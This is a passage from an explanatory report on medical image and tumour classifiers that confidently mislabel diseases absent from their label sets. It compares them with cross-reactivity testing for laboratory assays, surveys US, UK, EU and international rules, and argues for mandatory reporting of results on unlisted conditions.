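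Neither the Hamburg figures nor this comparison shows how many tumours of absent classes got a wrong label with a high score. Sill and colleagues checked their threshold by cross-validation, testing on samples held back from training, all of which belonged to listed classes. The classifier chose the right subclass for these samples 95% of the time.

Sill and colleagues think few clearly distinct tumour types remain undiscovered, because the number of new classes has levelled off. They estimate that at the current rate of 1,236 tumours a month, it takes 2.9 years to collect ten cases of a typical rare subclass, which makes up about one in every 4,300 tumours. The levelling-off applies only to patients whose samples reach the site, and they acknowledge that poorer countries are under-represented. Several of them own shares in the company that sells the classifier.

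### How laboratories list cross-reacting substances

Laboratory tests have a similar problem with chemicals, and their makers have a routine for it. An immunoassay uses antibodies to measure one substance, such as a drug in urine, and those antibodies can cross-react. A maker typically tests for this in four steps:

1. List substances that resemble the target or that samples are likely to contain, such as common medicines.
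2. Add a large amount of each one to a sample without the target, and run the test.
3. If the test reacts, find the concentration that gives the same reading as a known concentration of the target.
4. Print the results in the instructions.

The usual measure is

cross-reactivity = 100% × (concentration of the target) / (concentration of the other substance that gives the same reading)

If 10,000 nanograms per millilitre of a cold medicine gives the same reading as 500 of the drug a test is meant to detect, the medicine's cross-reactivity is 5%. A laboratory can then ask whether a patient's urine could contain that much of the medicine. Makers of tests for infections also check for cross-reactivity, for example by trying rapid COVID tests on other coronaviruses and on common bacteria from the nose and throat.

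The list helps laboratories anticipate false positives, though it doesn't prevent them. Laboratories commonly confirm a positive drug screen with a slower method, such as mass spectrometry, that can distinguish the target from related compounds.

An equivalent list for a classifier would need, for each unlisted disease tested:

- the number of patients, where their images came from, and how doctors confirmed the diagnosis
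- the share of images that got each label, not just the commonest one
- the share that got a confident label, and the share that any "no match" rule caught
- the version of the model and the threshold in use.

It should also name the likely diseases that the maker did not test, because readers may otherwise mistake a missing entry for a good result. The maker could choose diseases to test by how common they are in the intended patients and how closely they resemble the listed ones. Testing a few very strange inputs, such as photographs of furniture, would add little.

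The number of images limits what such a list can establish. If 47% of 50 scars are labelled as cancer, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 61%. With 200 scars, it narrows to between 40% and 54%. If none of 60 images gets a cancer label, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

Testing a classifier is harder than testing an assay in two ways. A chemist can buy a pure substance and add it to a sample, whereas a classifier's maker has to find enough patients with a confirmed rare disease. The results also apply to only one version of the model, because retraining can move the boundaries between labels. But once the maker has the images, running them through a new version takes minutes.

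If such images are unavailable, a maker of a two-label classifier could use DRAGen, the FDA's tool for sampling mixtures of familiar patients, to see which kind of error looks more likely. That would give one overall tendency instead of a result for each disease. In the skin contest, the share of cancer labels ranged from 30% for infections to 57% for scars, and a single figure would have hidden that variation.

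### What regulators currently require

Neither the main US and European rules nor the recent international drafts specifically require makers of image classifiers to test them on classes absent from their output set. Several contain general duties that could cover the problem.

In the United States, software that analyses medical images generally counts as a medical device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026 and kept image analysis outside the exemption. The FDA also dropped a discussion of automation bias as a factor in deciding whether software qualifies. A day later, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

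The most relevant FDA document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft on what companies should submit for AI devices and how they should manage them after approval. Its recommendations are non-binding, and the agency marks it "not for implementation". FDA earlier put the final version on its lower-priority B-list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A final version would also be non-binding, although FDA reviewers can ask for extra data on a particular device.

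In August 2026, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. According to The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, that would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. Such an assessment could include questions whose correct answer is not among the options, but the paper sets no current expectations.

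**United Kingdom.** The MHRA has been exploring the limits of intended purpose in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work through regulatory questions with the agency. At its February 2026 workshop, participants judged disclaimers insufficient and wanted makers to build technical limits into their products. They also warned that if a regulated product refuses too often, patients may turn to a general chatbot without such limits. The MHRA notes that the discussion covered only language-model products and does not represent its policy.

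MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (July 2026) includes a trial by TORTUS, a company whose software writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. TORTUS reports that there is no established way to detect when such a product drifts beyond its intended purpose, so detection largely depends on users reading every note. The concern is that the software will produce output outside that purpose, such as a diagnosis, whereas a fixed-label classifier forced to answer gives a wrong label that is still a permitted output.

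TORTUS built a guardrail against instructions that conflict with its product's purpose. The guardrail worked well on deliberate attacks in simulated tests but had little effect in real use, where hardly anyone attempted them. A classifier's maker could make the same mistake by testing a detector on noise and holiday photographs when the images it receives in practice show patients with scars and eczema.

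The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose by what the maker states in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. It requires makers to assess the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a similar duty for high-risk systems. As adopted, that duty would not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A hospital that runs a classifier intended for adults on children would be an example. The scar in the clinic falls under the duty to assess the risks of intended use.

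EU law is more explicit about laboratory tests. The separate regulation for them, also from 2017, requires makers to control cross-reactions, among other things. It also covers software that interprets laboratory samples, so the maker of a tumour classifier could have to address cross-reactions under a rule that has no counterpart for software that classifies skin photographs. The drafters presumably had chemical cross-reactions in mind, and how far the term extends to wrong labels is open to argument.

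The April 2026 draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) lists out-of-distribution inputs among the risks of AI devices. It recommends stress tests with noise and outliers, and device labeling that states known limitations. It also recommends that data cover everything the model is meant to encounter in clinical use, including patients without the disease in question. For a skin classifier, that should include people with scars or eczema. But the draft contains no specific test for absent classes, and the forum describes it as neither regulation nor guidance.

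ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) comes closer. It is a final draft from the International Organization for Standardization, on which members had until 21 May 2026 to vote, and it explains how to apply the organisation's existing risk-management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning. That standard requires makers to identify known and foreseeable hazards in the intended use. Two recommendations in the draft fit forced answers well:

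- Makers should consider cases where a device fails "silently", without alerting the user. A confident label for an unlisted disease is such a failure.
- If makers can't estimate how probable a harm is, they should judge the risk by its severity alone. A maker that doesn't know how many patients will have unlisted diseases therefore can't dismiss the risk by assuming there are few.

The draft also repeats the standard's order of priority for reducing risks: safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. A wider label list would be a design change, a "no match" output would be a protective measure, and a published table would be information, so a maker should not publish a table instead of making a feasible improvement to the device. However, the draft adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and does not apply to language models or other generative AI.

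### Should tests on absent classes be mandatory?

The best argument for requiring companies to test classifiers on conditions they have no label for, and to report the results, is that a company that does this voluntarily may lose sales. Suppose two skin classifiers both recognize 90% of harmless lesions as harmless in ordinary tests, but only one company publishes that its product labels half of all scars as cancer. A hospital may well choose the other product, which could be just as bad or worse. If every company had to report such results, publishing them would no longer be a disadvantage. Patients can't protect themselves, because someone with an unlisted disease doesn't know that it's missing from the label set.

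Companies have reasonable objections to tests on absent classes. Nobody can test every disease, images of rare ones are expensive to collect, and a small company might have to delay a useful product while it searches for them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument about generative AI. It warns that poorly calibrated rules, which can err in either direction, could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It does not discuss tests on absent classes.

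A fixed list of test diseases could also defeat its own purpose, because makers would train on those diseases and good results would then be weak evidence of performance on any others. For example, the X-ray detector trained on children's hands recognised other hands perfectly but did much worse on other parts of the body. A pass mark would give makers more reason to train on the listed diseases. It would also be hard to justify, since the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what a clinic does after one.

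These objections are stronger against a pass mark than against a duty to report. A regulator could require each maker to name the most common unlisted diagnoses among its intended patients and publish which labels its model gives them, without setting a pass mark. Testing ten diagnoses with 200 images each would take 2,000 images, which is manageable for common conditions such as scars and eczema. Makers could leave out rare diseases if they disclosed the omission. Training on the ten diagnoses would do no harm, because patients with those diseases would get better answers.

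Clinics could supply some of the data at little extra cost. In the example above, the clinic takes a biopsy after every alarm, so each year a pathologist diagnoses about 24 of the 50 lesions of types the classifier wasn't trained on. If the clinic passed those diagnoses to the maker, the published list could grow with use, as the tumour classifier gained new classes from its unmatched samples. But these biopsies would miss lesions that the classifier labelled harmless. To find rare cancers among those, the clinic would have to follow up a sample of patients who had no alarm.
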